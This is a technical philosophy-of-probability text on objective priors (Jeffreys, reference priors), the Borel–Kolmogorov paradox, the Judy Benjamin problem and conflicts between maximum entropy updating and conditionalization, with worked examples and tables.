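In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) defends averaging over all the ways of selecting a chord, instead of choosing one, against the philosopher Nicholas Shackel. He proves that every averaging scheme that treats segments of equal length alike gives the uniform distribution. But he concedes that the scheme needs a prior notion of length, because no distribution stays the same under every stretching of the scale. For example, if the lower half of the range is squeezed into the lower quarter, a uniform distribution ends up with half of its probability in that quarter and is no longer uniform. In his view, the notion of length has to come from a physical description of what someone is throwing.

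Jaynes admitted that he could not solve a problem about a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine. The probability that the mixture is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, and 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed. He suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could have all the required symmetries.

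### Jeffreys's prior and reference priors

The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys took the background measure from the experiment that will provide the data. His rule uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the data are to a parameter θ:

I(θ) = the expected value of ( d log p(data given θ) / dθ )².

Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of I(θ). For one toss of a coin with a chance θ of heads, the derivative is 1/θ after heads and −1/(1 − θ) after tails. Squaring these and weighting them by their probabilities gives

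I(θ) = θ/θ² + (1 − θ)/(1 − θ)² = 1/( θ(1 − θ) ).

A fixed number n of tosses multiplies this by n, which doesn't affect the shape of the prior. The prior density is therefore 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), which is highest near 0 and 1.

The rule is invariant, meaning that it gives every interval the same probability whichever parameter the statistician uses. Let φ be another parameter for the same coin, such as θ³ or the odds of heads. By the chain rule, I(φ) = I(θ)(dθ/dφ)², so √I(φ) dφ = √I(θ) dθ. For example, the probability that the chance of heads is below 1/4 is 1/3, whether the statistician applies the rule to θ or to θ³. This property is attractive for any model whose parameters have no natural scale, including the weights of a neural network.

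The drawback is that the prior depends on the experiment, even when the coin and the statistician's knowledge of it are the same. If she instead plans to toss until the third head, the expected number of tosses is 3/θ, so the Fisher information becomes 3/(θ²(1 − θ)) and the prior is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)).

Jaynes's symmetry argument gives another prior for the coin. He imagined a population with conflicting opinions about θ and asked what spread of opinions would stay the same after everyone received one more piece of evidence. The evidence multiplies everyone's odds by a common factor, and only a density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) is unchanged. After a single head, a reasoner with this prior is practically certain that every toss will land heads. Jaynes finds such certainty sensible when testing whether an unlabelled chemical dissolves in water, since if one sample dissolves, the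 others will too. He recommends the uniform prior for someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible.

| Prior | Density proportional to | Probability of heads after 3 heads in 12 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | .286 |
| Jeffreys, 12 tosses planned | 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | .269 |
| Jaynes's symmetry | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | .250 |
| Jeffreys, tossing until the third head | 1/(θ√(1 − θ)) | .240 |

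With 300 heads in 1,200 tosses, all four probabilities lie between .2499 and .2504, where the last row assumes a plan to stop at the 300th head. The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce.

With several parameters, Jeffreys's rule can fail even when data are plentiful. Berger (2025) considers it great for a single parameter but "bad in higher dimensions", and cites a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott posed in 1948. Suppose a laboratory weighs many objects twice each to estimate σ, the standard deviation of its scale's errors. Each object's unknown weight adds another factor of 1/σ to the prior, which favours small errors. As the laboratory weighs more objects, the estimated variance of the errors approaches half its true value.

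José Bernardo's reference priors, which he introduced in 1979, can avoid this result. Bernardo chooses the prior for which many repetitions of the experiment would be expected to teach the most, measured by the relative entropy of the posterior to the prior. After n repetitions the posterior is nearly normal with variance 1/(nI(θ)). The expected gain from a prior π is then approximately

−∫ π(θ) log( π(θ)/√I(θ) ) dθ + a constant.

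This is Jaynes's continuous entropy with √I(θ) as the background measure, so for one parameter Bernardo's rule usually gives Jeffreys's prior. For several parameters, the statistician ranks them by importance and builds the prior in stages. If she ranks the variance of the scale's errors first, the estimate converges to the true value. A different ranking can give a different prior, so two people with different questions about the same data may start from different priors.

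### Seidenfeld's objection to invariance rules

Seidenfeld argued in 1979 that invariance rules of this kind conflict with conditionalization. In the box example, for instance, suppose the reasoner will measure the side with a ruler whose errors are normal with a known spread. The Fisher information is then constant in X, and Jeffreys's rule gives the side a uniform distribution. If she plans instead to measure the volume by filling the box with water, again with normal errors, the rule gives the volume a uniform distribution. If she plans both measurements and their spreads are numerically equal, the side's density is proportional to √(1 + 9x⁴), and the side is shorter than half a metre with probability .34.

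Now suppose she starts with the ruler prior, measures the side, and then conditions on the volume measurement. A colleague starts with the water prior and makes the same measurements in the opposite order. They end with the same data but different opinions, because their priors differed by a factor of 3x² and conditioning doesn't remove that factor. Someone who conditions from a single prior gets the same result in either order, but has to ignore the prior the rule gives for at least one of the experiments.

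A defender could apply the rule once, to the combined experiment. This removes the dependence on order, but an unplanned third measurement would require a new prior and redoing the analysis with all the data. Someone who follows Williamson in recomputing beliefs from the total evidence might accept that. Bernardo answers that a reference prior is a standard starting point for showing what the data contribute, not a description of anyone's beliefs, so it can reasonably depend on how the data arise. This answers Seidenfeld but gives up the claim that the prior is the rational opinion of an ignorant person.

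Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, notes that objective Bayesian methods are widely used in practice, and recommends confidence in formal techniques and more caution about casual ones. Kadane (2006) objects that Jeffreys priors, reference priors, invariance and maximum entropy contradict one another, and prefers that statisticians study the subject matter of each application. Some recommended priors are also incoherent, meaning that a person who uses them can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss. Eaton and Freedman (2004), in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, construct such bets against a popular uninformative prior for covariance matrices, which describe how several quantities vary together.

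### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

Conditionalization has a similar problem. If E is the event that a continuous quantity takes an exact value, E has prior probability zero, so the usual ratio for P(A given E) becomes 0/0. Statisticians use a ratio of densities instead, but the result can depend on how they describe E. This is called the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025) give an example in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*. A reasoner learns that two independent quantities, X₁ and X₂, each with a standard normal distribution, are equal. If she conditions on their difference being 0, the density of X₁ is proportional to exp(−x²), which is highest at zero. If she conditions on their ratio being 1, the density is proportional to |x| exp(−x²), which vanishes at zero. The probability that X₁ lies between −1/2 and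 1/2 is 0.52 if she uses the difference and 0.22 if she uses the ratio. On a graph, the pairs with a difference close to 0 form a strip of constant width, while the pairs with a ratio close to 1 form a wedge that narrows to a point at the origin. Both shrink to the same line, but the wedge puts less weight near the origin.

In the classic version, a point is chosen uniformly on a globe, and the reasoner learns that it lies on a particular meridian circle. The probability that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/3 if she treats the circle as the limit of a shrinking band of constant width, and 1/2 if she treats it as the limit of a shrinking range of longitudes, which is widest at the equator.

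Trésor and Lukashchuk add a metric, which defines the distance between any two possibilities. They minimize relative entropy to the prior, subject to a limit on the expected squared distance from the event E. They cap the distance for technical reasons, but this doesn't affect the result. The solution multiplies the prior by exp(−a d²), where d is the distance to E and a grows as the limit tightens. As the limit approaches zero, the probability concentrates on E. They prove that this procedure has at most one result for a given metric, and give conditions under which a result exists. The result agrees with ordinary conditionalization when E has positive probability.

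The proposal must therefore assume a metric, as Jaynes had to assume a background measure. Trésor and Lukashchuk acknowledge this and suggest choosing the metric to match the instrument that reported E. They tested this by simulating an analyst who learns an object's compass direction and estimates its tilt. A camera's error is an angle in space, while a dial's error is a difference between readings. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, intervals meant to contain the true tilt 90 percent of the time did so reliably only when the analyst's metric matched the instrument. The mismatch mattered less as the noise decreased. With real data on ancient magnetic fields, where the right metric is in dispute, metrics based on the geometry of the sphere predicted new measurements better than one based on a flat map at seven of 11 sites, by a small average margin.

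In this resolution, the metric largely determines the answer. Conditioning on everything within a small distance of E, and then shrinking that distance, gives the same answer as Trésor and Lukashchuk's limit, under the conditions they use to prove that the limit exists. Entropy offers a justification for the limit and a convenient way to compute it. If the reasoner learns only that X₁ equals X₂, and not how anyone found out, she has no instrument from which to infer a metric.

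## The Judy Benjamin problem

The best-known objection to minimum relative entropy updating came from van Fraassen, a philosopher who had written sympathetically about it. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) gives three reasons in favour of the method. It agrees with conditionalization and with Jeffrey's rule wherever they apply, and it seems to stop a reasoner from jumping to conclusions. Van Fraassen then applied it to evidence that specifies a conditional probability, which neither older rule covers.

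### A lost patrol and a radio message

The story continues a scene from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's Blue Army patrol gets lost during war games. Half of the terrain is Blue territory and half is Red, and each half is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She reaches her own headquarters by radio and describes what she remembers of the patrol's movements. The duty officer replies that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters Company area. Then the radio fails. The problem is how confident Judy should now be that she is in Blue territory.

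Let b be her new probability for Blue. The message fixes the proportions within Red at 3/4 and 1/4, and it doesn't affect the proportions within Blue, so b is all that remains to be settled. The relative entropy of the new distribution to the old one is

b log( b / ½ ) + (1 − b) log( (1 − b) / ½ ) + (1 − b) D,

where D is the relative entropy of (3/4, 1/4) to (1/2, 1/2):

D = ¾ log( ¾ / ½ ) + ¼ log( ¼ / ½ ) ≈ 0.131.

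The first two terms measure the shift between Blue and Red, and their sum is smallest when b stays at 1/2. The last term measures the change within Red, weighted by the new probability of Red. Judy can therefore reduce the total by moving some probability out of Red. Setting the derivative to zero gives b/(1 − b) = exp(D) ≈ 1.14, so b is about .533. She gets the same result by multiplying Red's old weight by exp(−D), about .877, and rescaling.

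If the officer announces some other probability q for the Headquarters area given Red, then D = log 2 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q). D is zero when q is 1/2 and positive otherwise.

| Odds for Headquarters, given Red | Blue | Red Headquarters | Red Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | .500 | .250 | .250 |
| 3 to 1 | .533 | .351 | .117 |
| 7 to 1 | .578 | .369 | .053 |
| 99 to 1 | .654 | .342 | .003 |
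| Red Second ruled out | .667 | .333 | 0 |

The probability of Blue would also have risen to .533 if the odds had been 3 to 1 in favour of the Second Company area. The rise therefore does not depend on the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters, which van Fraassen joked was leading Judy to "indulge in wishful thinking".

### Two intuitions about Blue

Most people think that the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2, with 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) reports that van Fraassen found this in informal surveys of seminar and conference audiences. The officer has told Judy what to expect if she is in Red, and that doesn't seem to bear on whether she is there.

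Peter Williams, who had defended the entropy rule in 1980, pointed out a difficulty with this view in letters to van Fraassen. Suppose the officer says that if Judy is in Red, she is certainly in the Headquarters area. Judy can then rule out Red Second, and conditionalizing on that leaves three equally probable areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue rises to 2/3. Someone who answers 1/2 whatever the odds contradicts conditionalization in this case. If they make an exception for it, their answer jumps from 1/2 to 2/3 when odds of a million to one become certainty. The entropy rule's answer rises smoothly to 2/3, and van Fraassen thought this might begin to provide the further justification the rule needed. In *A problem for relative information minimizers, continued*, van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986) made agreement with conditionalization in such cases their first principle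 for any update rule.

In *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (2010), Luc Bovens studied the case of certainty separately, comparing it with a puzzle about a woman whom experimenters wake on Monday only, or on both Monday and Tuesday, depending on a coin toss. They erase her memory of any earlier waking. The two coin outcomes and two days make four cells, like Judy's map, and on waking the woman can rule out one of them. Bovens concluded that Judy's confidence should change when she is certain, but later retracted the analysis.

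Continuity counts against an answer of 1/2, but it doesn't establish .533. Van Fraassen and his two co-authors also presented two other measures of distance that agree with Jeffrey's rule and give different answers for Judy. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, extend this point to the f-divergences, the family that includes relative entropy. Minimizing any of them agrees with Jeffrey's rule, and each multiplies Judy's odds of being in Blue by its own factor. Their formulas give these results for three members of the family:

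| Divergence minimized | Factor for odds of 3 to 1 | Blue, odds of 3 to 1 | Blue, Red Second ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | 1.072 | .517 | .667 |
| Relative entropy | 1.140 | .533 | .667 |
| Chi-squared | 1.250 | .556 | .667 |

All three rise smoothly to 2/3. Justifying .533 in particular takes a further premise, such as the requirement about reweighting in the 2026 reformulation theorem.

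### A change of mind that Judy could foresee

Grove and Halpern raise another complaint. Suppose Judy knows in advance that headquarters will announce odds of either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3. Either message will raise her probability for Blue to .533. If she can foresee that, it is hard to see why she should wait for the message before raising it. If she were conditioning, her probabilities after the two messages would have to average to her present one, as with the bulletins about rain and a late train. Their average is .533, but her present probability is .5.

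In *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, McCutcheon rejects .533 on the grounds that it violates reflection, the principle that present opinions should match the opinions one expects to have after learning more.

Teddy Seidenfeld had already proved a general result of this kind in *Entropy and Uncertainty*, strengthening a 1971 theorem by Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony. Grünwald and Halpern describe it as showing that, under very weak conditions, conditioning in an enlarged space can't reproduce the probabilities the entropy rule gives after a report of a conditional probability. The reason is clear when every possible message gives odds within Red. D is positive for any odds other than those Judy starts with, so every message that changes her odds raises her probability of Blue. Her average probability of Blue after the message can equal her present one only if she is certain that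 headquarters will announce the odds she already accepts.

As with the bulletins, adding another possible message can restore the agreement with conditioning. Suppose there is a 6.1 percent chance that the officer tells Judy she is definitely in Red, and that otherwise he is equally likely to announce odds of 3 to 1 or 1 to 3. The probability of Blue falls to 0 after the first message and rises to .533 after either of the others, so its average is .5. But the required chance depends on the odds he might announce, and for 7 to 1 or 1 to 7 it would be 13.6 percent.

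Van Fraassen's wording makes such messages relevant, because the officer begins by saying that he doesn't know whether Judy has left Blue territory. McCutcheon points out that if the officer would have told her had he ruled out Blue, then hearing that he hasn't gives her a reason to become more confident that she is in Blue territory, so a small rise in that probability would be reasonable. McCutcheon argues that the entropy rule still violates reflection under this protocol, provided that a larger area is no easier to rule out than a smaller one when Judy is in neither. That assumption seems fair if she knows nothing about the officer's sources.

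### Conditioning on what headquarters believes

Van Fraassen treats the message as a constraint, an instruction to adopt opinions with certain proportions. Grove and Halpern treat it as a fact about the officer. When he speaks, Judy's own probability for the Headquarters area given Red is 1/2, so "3/4" can't be a true report of her opinions, but it can be a true report of his. She can condition on that report if she has opinions about what headquarters might believe. Grove and Halpern make five assumptions:

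- Headquarters has a probability for each of the four areas.
- Before the message, Judy spreads her own probability evenly over every combination of four such numbers.
- Headquarters could send only messages of this form, and the one it sends is true.
- The announced figure is accurate to within some small margin, which gives Judy an event of positive probability to condition on.
- Judy trusts headquarters, so her probability for each area is the average of the probabilities that headquarters might have.

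Under the second assumption, headquarters' probability for Blue averages 1/2 and is independent of how headquarters divides Red. Judy learns only about that division from the message, so the average for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever odds the officer announces. She adopts that average because she trusts him, and her probability for Blue no longer shows the predictable rise that the rule produces.

This argument depends mainly on independence, along with Judy's trust and the limit on possible messages. An even spread is only one way to get that independence. Grove and Halpern acknowledge that what counts as even depends on which numbers describe headquarters' beliefs, as it does for any continuous quantity. For example, Judy could spread her probability evenly over headquarters' probability for Blue and its proportions within each territory. Blue would stay at 1/2, because the independence would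 remain. But assuming that headquarters' division of Red is unrelated to its opinion about Blue comes close to assuming that Blue stays at 1/2.

That assumption could easily be false. Suppose the officer also started with a probability of 1/4 for each area, and his only evidence is Judy's description, perhaps of a stream and a radio mast. His odds of 3 to 1 mean that someone in Red Headquarters is three times as likely to give that description as someone in Red Second. He hasn't said how likely someone in Blue is to give it. The table shows how Bayes' theorem changes the probability of Blue under four possibilities.

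| Likelihood of the description in Blue, compared with Red Second | Blue after the message |
|---|---|
| The same | .333 |
| 2 times | .500 |
| 2.28 times | .533 |
| 3 times, as in Red Headquarters | .600 |

The popular answer is right if the description fits Blue exactly as well as it fits Red on average, which makes the factor for Blue 2. The entropy answer is right if that factor is 3 to the power 3/4, or about 2.28. The story contains no evidence for either number. If Judy is unsure what evidence the officer has, the possibilities might average out to 1/2, but then her answer comes from her opinions about his evidence rather than from the words she heard.

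McCutcheon also finds Grove and Halpern's even spread unrealistic. It makes headquarters over 390 times as likely to give Blue a probability between .267 and .268 as one below .001. Yet an officer could well have conclusive evidence that Judy is in Red, and would then give Blue a probability below .001. He also objects that it isn't clear how the method would work for someone who started with a probability of 2/5 for Blue, or what Judy should change if she thought headquarters was especially well informed.

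Grove and Halpern's result holds even when the announced probability is 1, the case where Williams expected conditionalization to give Blue a probability of 2/3. They reply that "within a tiny margin of 1" doesn't mean that headquarters has ruled out Red Second. McCutcheon works out what happens as that margin, ε, shrinks to zero. If Judy learns that Red Second's share of Red is at most ε, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. If she learns that the probability of Red Second is at most ε, the probability of Blue approaches 2/3. The two reports converge on the same event but lead to different limits, as in the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Grove and Halpern's reply answers Williams only if headquarters can never rule out an area completely, because their even spread gives that possibility a probability of zero.

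McCutcheon's own answer for the case of certainty puts the probability of Blue between 1/2 and 2/3. Suppose headquarters has a 40 percent chance of ruling out either Red area when Judy isn't in it, a 20 percent chance of ruling out Blue when she isn't there, and separate evidence about each area. It rules out only Red Second. If Judy weren't in Red Headquarters, that area would have been more likely to be ruled out than Blue would have been if she weren't in Blue. The fact that Red Headquarters wasn't ruled out is therefore stronger evidence that she is there. Conditioning on what headquarters did and didn't rule out gives Blue a probability of .6. McCutcheon calls this regression to the mean, because the probabilities of the two remaining areas move closer together. He doesn't give an exact figure for the general case and doubts that there is one.

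Even a conditionalizer who accepts Grove and Halpern's approach has a practical difficulty. As Grünwald and Halpern observe, Judy almost certainly had no enlarged space in mind before she called, and she couldn't have known what form it should take until she heard the reply. She has to construct her prior opinions about the message after receiving it.

### Reversing the arguments of relative entropy

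In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), Douven and Romeijn treat the message as a conditional statement, "if you are in Red, then the odds are 3 to 1". They assume that such a statement is sometimes irrelevant to whether its "if" clause is true, and that it is irrelevant in Judy's case. Judy should then keep Blue at 1/2 and change only the proportions within Red, which gives 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second. Following the philosopher Richard Bradley, they call this Adams conditioning. It is a special case of Jeffrey's rule.

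A distance measure gives the same answer if Judy reverses the arguments of relative entropy, minimizing D(old, new) instead of D(new, old). The measure again splits into two parts:

½ log( ½ / b ) + ½ log( ½ / (1 − b) ) + ½ D( old proportions in Red, new proportions in Red ).

The change within Red is now weighted by Red's old probability, 1/2. Judy can't reduce that term by moving probability into Blue, so the minimum is at b = 1/2 for any odds short of certainty.

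Douven and Romeijn answer Williams with an example. Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have drinks at the Westcliff hotel, indoors if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains tomorrow, they can't have drinks there. If Sarah only ruled out "rain and drinks", as Williams's argument suggests, she would become less confident of rain. That would be absurd, because a wedding booking has no bearing on the weather.

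Eva and colleagues reply that, besides the conditional, Sarah learns that something will prevent them from having drinks indoors, and she considers this independent of rain. Once she conditions on it, "rain and drinks" is already impossible, so the conditional rules out nothing further and her probability for rain stays the same. This seems the better account of the example, and it preserves conditionalization. Judy's case is harder because she doesn't know what lies behind the officer's statement, whereas Sarah can guess what sort of fact lies behind Marian's.

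Other conditionals should change the probability of the "if" clause. In another of Douven and Romeijn's examples, a jeweller's shop has been robbed and the jeweller shot. Kate thinks Henry may be the robber but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. When an inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, she becomes less confident that Henry was the robber. For such cases, Douven and Romeijn propose a Hellinger distance with weights that express how reluctant a person is to change each probability. They don't say where the weights come from, and they suggest that choosing an update rule may be an art.

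McCutcheon argues that keeping the probability of the "if" clause fixed leads to inconsistency. Suppose headquarters has ruled out only Red Second. An officer might say, "If you are in Red, you are not in the Second Company area." Keeping the probability of Red fixed gives Blue 1/2. An officer with different reporting habits might say, "If you are not in Red Headquarters, you are not in Red Second." Keeping the probability of Red Headquarters fixed at 1/4 gives Blue 3/4. Judy would learn from either statement that headquarters has ruled out Red Second, so her probability for Blue should be the same in both cases. The objection is convincing against a general rule, but less so against Douven and Romeijn's more modest claim that the context shows when an "if" clause is irrelevant.

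Eva and colleagues do want a general rule and also choose reversed relative entropy, but their argument doesn't rely on the popular answer of 1/2. They argue that, among the probabilities that satisfy the constraint, Judy should adopt those she expects to be most accurate, judged by her old probabilities. If she measures inaccuracy by the logarithmic loss, this means minimizing D(old, new). They then cite a theorem that relative entropy is the only divergence that is both an f-divergence, and so agrees with Jeffrey's rule, and a Bregman divergence, the kind that comes from expected inaccuracy. The reversed measure therefore satisfies both requirements, whereas minimizing D(new, old) does not minimize expected inaccuracy under any suitable loss.

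The argument depends on evaluating Judy's new opinions by her old ones, which is odd when she has just learned that some of the old ones were wrong. Her old distribution divides the probability of Red equally, but an officer she trusts has told her to divide it 3 to 1. The rule also has the discontinuity that troubled van Fraassen. Eva and colleagues accept that Judy should conditionalize if the message rules out Red Second, so the probability of Blue stays at 1/2 for all odds short of certainty and then jumps to 2/3. At certainty, the reversed divergence is infinite for every distribution that satisfies the constraint, because it divides a positive old probability by zero. Minimizing it gives 2/3 only if she ignores the infinite term.

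### A report that leaves nothing out

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends .533 by arguing that Judy is being charitable to the officer, assuming that his report leaves out no relevant information, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, notes that Vasudevan also obtains the entropy answer by conditioning in an enlarged space.

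Conditioning can produce that answer when there are many patrols. Suppose 20 patrols land independently, each equally likely to be in any of the four areas, and the officer reports only that three-quarters of those in Red are in the Headquarters area. If four patrols are in Red, the chance of exactly that split is 25 percent. If 12 are in Red, it is 5.4 percent, because an uneven split is less likely in a larger group. The report is therefore evidence that fewer patrols landed in Red. Given the report, a patrol picked at random from the 20 has a .547 probability of being in Blue, which approaches .533 as the number of patrols grows.

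In this setting, .533 is the right probability for Blue if the group is large, so the rise isn't wishful thinking. But this requires the officer's figure to be a tally of many patrols, including Judy's, and Judy to have no other information about where they landed. In van Fraassen's story, the officer has heard a description from one lost patrol. McCutcheon's *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019) examines the example that led Vasudevan to his interpretation and gives a new one that favours the reversed divergence. If each rule has an example that supports it, we can't choose between them from the wording of the message.

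Leendert Huisman concludes that Judy should not settle on a single probability for Blue. In the example of the stream and the radio mast, she might assume only that her description fits Blue at least as well as Red Second and no better than Red Headquarters. Her probability for Blue would then range from .333 to .6, and she would need to ask the officer about Blue to narrow that range.

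## Does maximum entropy conflict with conditionalization?

The throw of a die provides a simpler example of the same kind of shift as Judy's toward Blue, which she could have foreseen. The evidence in the die example is an expected score, and one can follow the conflict with conditionalization step by step.

Maximum entropy and conditionalization agree over a wide range of cases. In *Entropy and Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld proved that they agree whenever the prior is uniform and each constraint gives probability 1 to an event that the reasoner has learned occurred. For example, if she learns that a die came up odd, both methods give 1/3 to each odd face. If she then learns that the roll was higher than 2, both give 1/2 to three and 1/2 to five. She would reach the same probabilities if she learned the two facts in the opposite order. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with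 Data and Moments*, explain that observations commute in this way because a later observation can't undo an earlier one.

### An odd roll

Seidenfeld's counterexample combines an event with an expected value. Suppose the reasoner knows that a die has an expected score of 3.5, so MaxEnt gives each face 1/6. She then learns that the roll was odd. Conditionalization gives 1/3 to each of 1, 3 and 5, which lowers the expected score to 3. If she applies MaxEnt to both pieces of information, she needs a distribution over the odd faces that still has a mean of 3.5. Its probabilities are proportional to exp(λx), so with t = exp(2λ) the constraint becomes

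1 + 3t + 5t² = 3.5(1 + t + t²), or 3t² − t − 5 = 0.

The positive solution is t ≈ 1.468. The probabilities are .216 for a one, .318 for a three and .466 for a five.

She now considers a five more than twice as probable as a one, although she began by considering them equally probable and has learned only that the roll was odd. If she had learned that it was even, she would have given .466 to a two, .318 to a four and .216 to a six. Each report has a probability of 1/2, so her probabilities for a two and for a five after the report each average .233. She therefore knows before hearing the report that her probability for each of these faces will, on average, rise.

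The natural reply is that she should not have kept the old expectation. She expected a score of 3.5 when she knew nothing else about the roll, and that expectation no longer applies once she knows the roll was odd. If she instead minimizes relative entropy to her current distribution, subject only to the new fact, she gets 1/3 for each odd face, as conditionalization requires. The reply is even more compelling if she learns that the roll was three or lower, because no distribution over 1, 2 and 3 has a mean of 3.5, so keeping the constraint would leave her with no distribution to adopt.

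This reply saves minimum relative entropy updating from the counterexample. It is harder to reconcile with the original rule, which requires her to satisfy all the information she has. Once she learns that a roll was odd, its expected score is 3, but the die's long-run average is still 3.5. She has to know which of these two quantities a constraint describes before she can decide whether to keep it, and maximizing entropy doesn't help her determine that.

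### When an old constraint lapses

Giffin and Caticha propose that when a new constraint supersedes an old one, the reasoner should update sequentially, starting from her current distribution and imposing only the new constraint. When the old constraint still holds, they propose that she impose both together on her original prior.

Giffin and Caticha give the example of a factory that makes loaded dice. The dice differ, but on average a two is twice as likely as a five. A customer buys one die and tosses it repeatedly. He uses the factory average to set a prior and then updates on the tosses by Bayes' theorem, because the tosses concern the die he owns and take precedence over the average. An engineer at the factory tosses dice picked at random from the whole output. He is studying the population that the average describes, so Giffin and Caticha have him keep the average as a constraint when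 he updates. His final distribution is the Bayesian one multiplied by an exponential factor, which makes the expected chance of a two twice that of a five whatever he observed.

The customer's case is convincing, but the engineer's is less so. If the ratio is a fact about the frequencies in the factory's output, he could condition on it, which would exclude every set of frequencies with a different ratio. If he instead uses the constraint, which only fixes the ratio of two expected values, he still gives some probability to frequencies that contradict what he knows.

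Dropping old constraints also makes the order of information matter. Suppose a reasoner starts with equal probabilities for the six faces of a die. She receives two reports, one that the expected score is 4.5 and one that the probability of an even score is .5.

| Updates | Probability of a six | Probability of an even score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score first, then even score | .294 | .500 | 4.41 |
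| Even score first, then expected score | .347 | .592 | 4.50 |
| Both together | .308 | .500 | 4.50 |

In either order, the later update changes what the earlier one fixed. When one of the reports is that an event occurred, this happens in only one order. If she learns that the expected score is 4.5 and then that the roll was odd, she assigns a five probability .587, and her expected score falls to 3.91. If she learns that the roll was odd and then that the expected score is 4.5, she assigns a five probability .788, the same as when she imposes both together, because minimizing relative entropy never restores a possibility she has already excluded.

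Giffin and Caticha see no inconsistency here, because each procedure represents a different state of information. But two people might read the same two reports in different orders, and the order alone gives neither of them a reason to think the later report cancels the earlier one. They need to know how the reports arose, as does anyone who conditionalizes. Jeffrey conditioning also depends on order when successive reports concern different partitions, so the problem is not specific to maximum entropy.

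### The Friedman–Shimony theorem

Dropping outdated constraints doesn't remove a difficulty that Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found in 1971, because it arises with a single constraint. They asked what a reasoner would have to believe beforehand if her MaxEnt response to an expected value were really a case of conditioning. Suppose she gives each face of a die 1/6 and treats "the expected score is r" as an event in an enlarged space. She doesn't yet know r, but she has a probability distribution over its possible values. The proof then takes four steps:

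1. After learning r, she gives face x the MaxEnt probability p(x given r) = exp(λx)/Z. The multiplier λ depends on r and is zero only if r = 3.5.
2. If she is conditioning, these probabilities must average to her present ones. For every face x, the average of p(x given r) over the possible values of r, weighted by how probable she finds them, has to be 1/6.
3. Because of the exponential form, p(2 given r) is the geometric mean of p(1 given r) and p(3 given r), meaning the square root of their product. A geometric mean is smaller than the ordinary mean unless the two numbers are equal. So p(2 given r) is less than half the sum of p(1 given r) and p(3 given r), except when λ = 0.
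4. If she gave any positive probability to values of r other than 3.5, the average for a two would therefore be less than half the sum of the averages for a one and a three. But all three averages are 1/6. She must therefore be certain, with probability 1, that r will be 3.5.

The argument covers every r strictly between 1 and 6, and comparing other faces rules out r = 1 and r = 6. The table shows what goes wrong when she thinks r is equally likely to be 2.5 or 4.5.

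| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning r = 2.5 | .347 | .240 | .165 | .114 | .079 | .054 |
| After learning r = 4.5 | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 |
| Average of the two | .201 | .159 | .140 | .140 | .159 | .201 |
| Before the report | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 |

Each MaxEnt distribution follows a convex curve, one that bends upward, and an average of convex curves is also convex, so it can't be flat unless all of them are. The original proof assumed that one of the outcomes has the average value, but no face of a die has 3.5 spots. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed this assumption. His proof covers any quantity with at least three distinct values, because a strictly convex curve can't reach the same height three times. The theorem doesn't apply to a coin. If heads counts as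 1 and tails as 0, an expected value of r means a probability r of heads, and many different opinions about r average to 1/2.

Friedman and Shimony were writing about statistical mechanics, where the outcomes are the energy levels of a physical system and the constraint is its expected energy. Friedman (1973) writes in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* that a physicist who knows only the energy levels would therefore have to be certain that the system is in equilibrium with surroundings at infinite temperature.

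Friedman also gives a more intuitive version of the complaint. Information about the expected value r can lower the probability of the middle outcome but never raise it. For an ordinary die, the middle outcome is "three or four". Its probability starts at .333 and falls to .280 if r is 2.5 or 4.5, and to .208 if r is 2 or 5. Friedman argues that a probability that might fall but can't rise was too high to begin with. A bookmaker could exploit a reasoner who knows that r will be either 2.5 or 4.5. She will pay 33 cents for a ticket that pays one euro on "three or four" and sell it back for 28 cents after learning either value, so she is certain to lose five cents.

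The theorem still allows MaxEnt to agree with conditionalization on an individual report. Grünwald and Halpern point out that Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell had studied a different question, which was when a revised distribution could result from conditioning in some larger space. For the report "r = 4.5" alone, such a space exists if the report's prior probability is at most about .48. But her distributions after all the possible reports, weighted by the reports' probabilities, must average to her prior, and they can't if the others are also MaxEnt distributions for expected scores.

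### Replies from the 1970s

The early defenders of MaxEnt denied that the theorem was a problem. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, considered a quantity with seven possible values, 1 to 7. They noted that the statements "the expected value is 4" and "I have no reason to choose one value over another" lead to the same distribution, and concluded that they mean the same thing.

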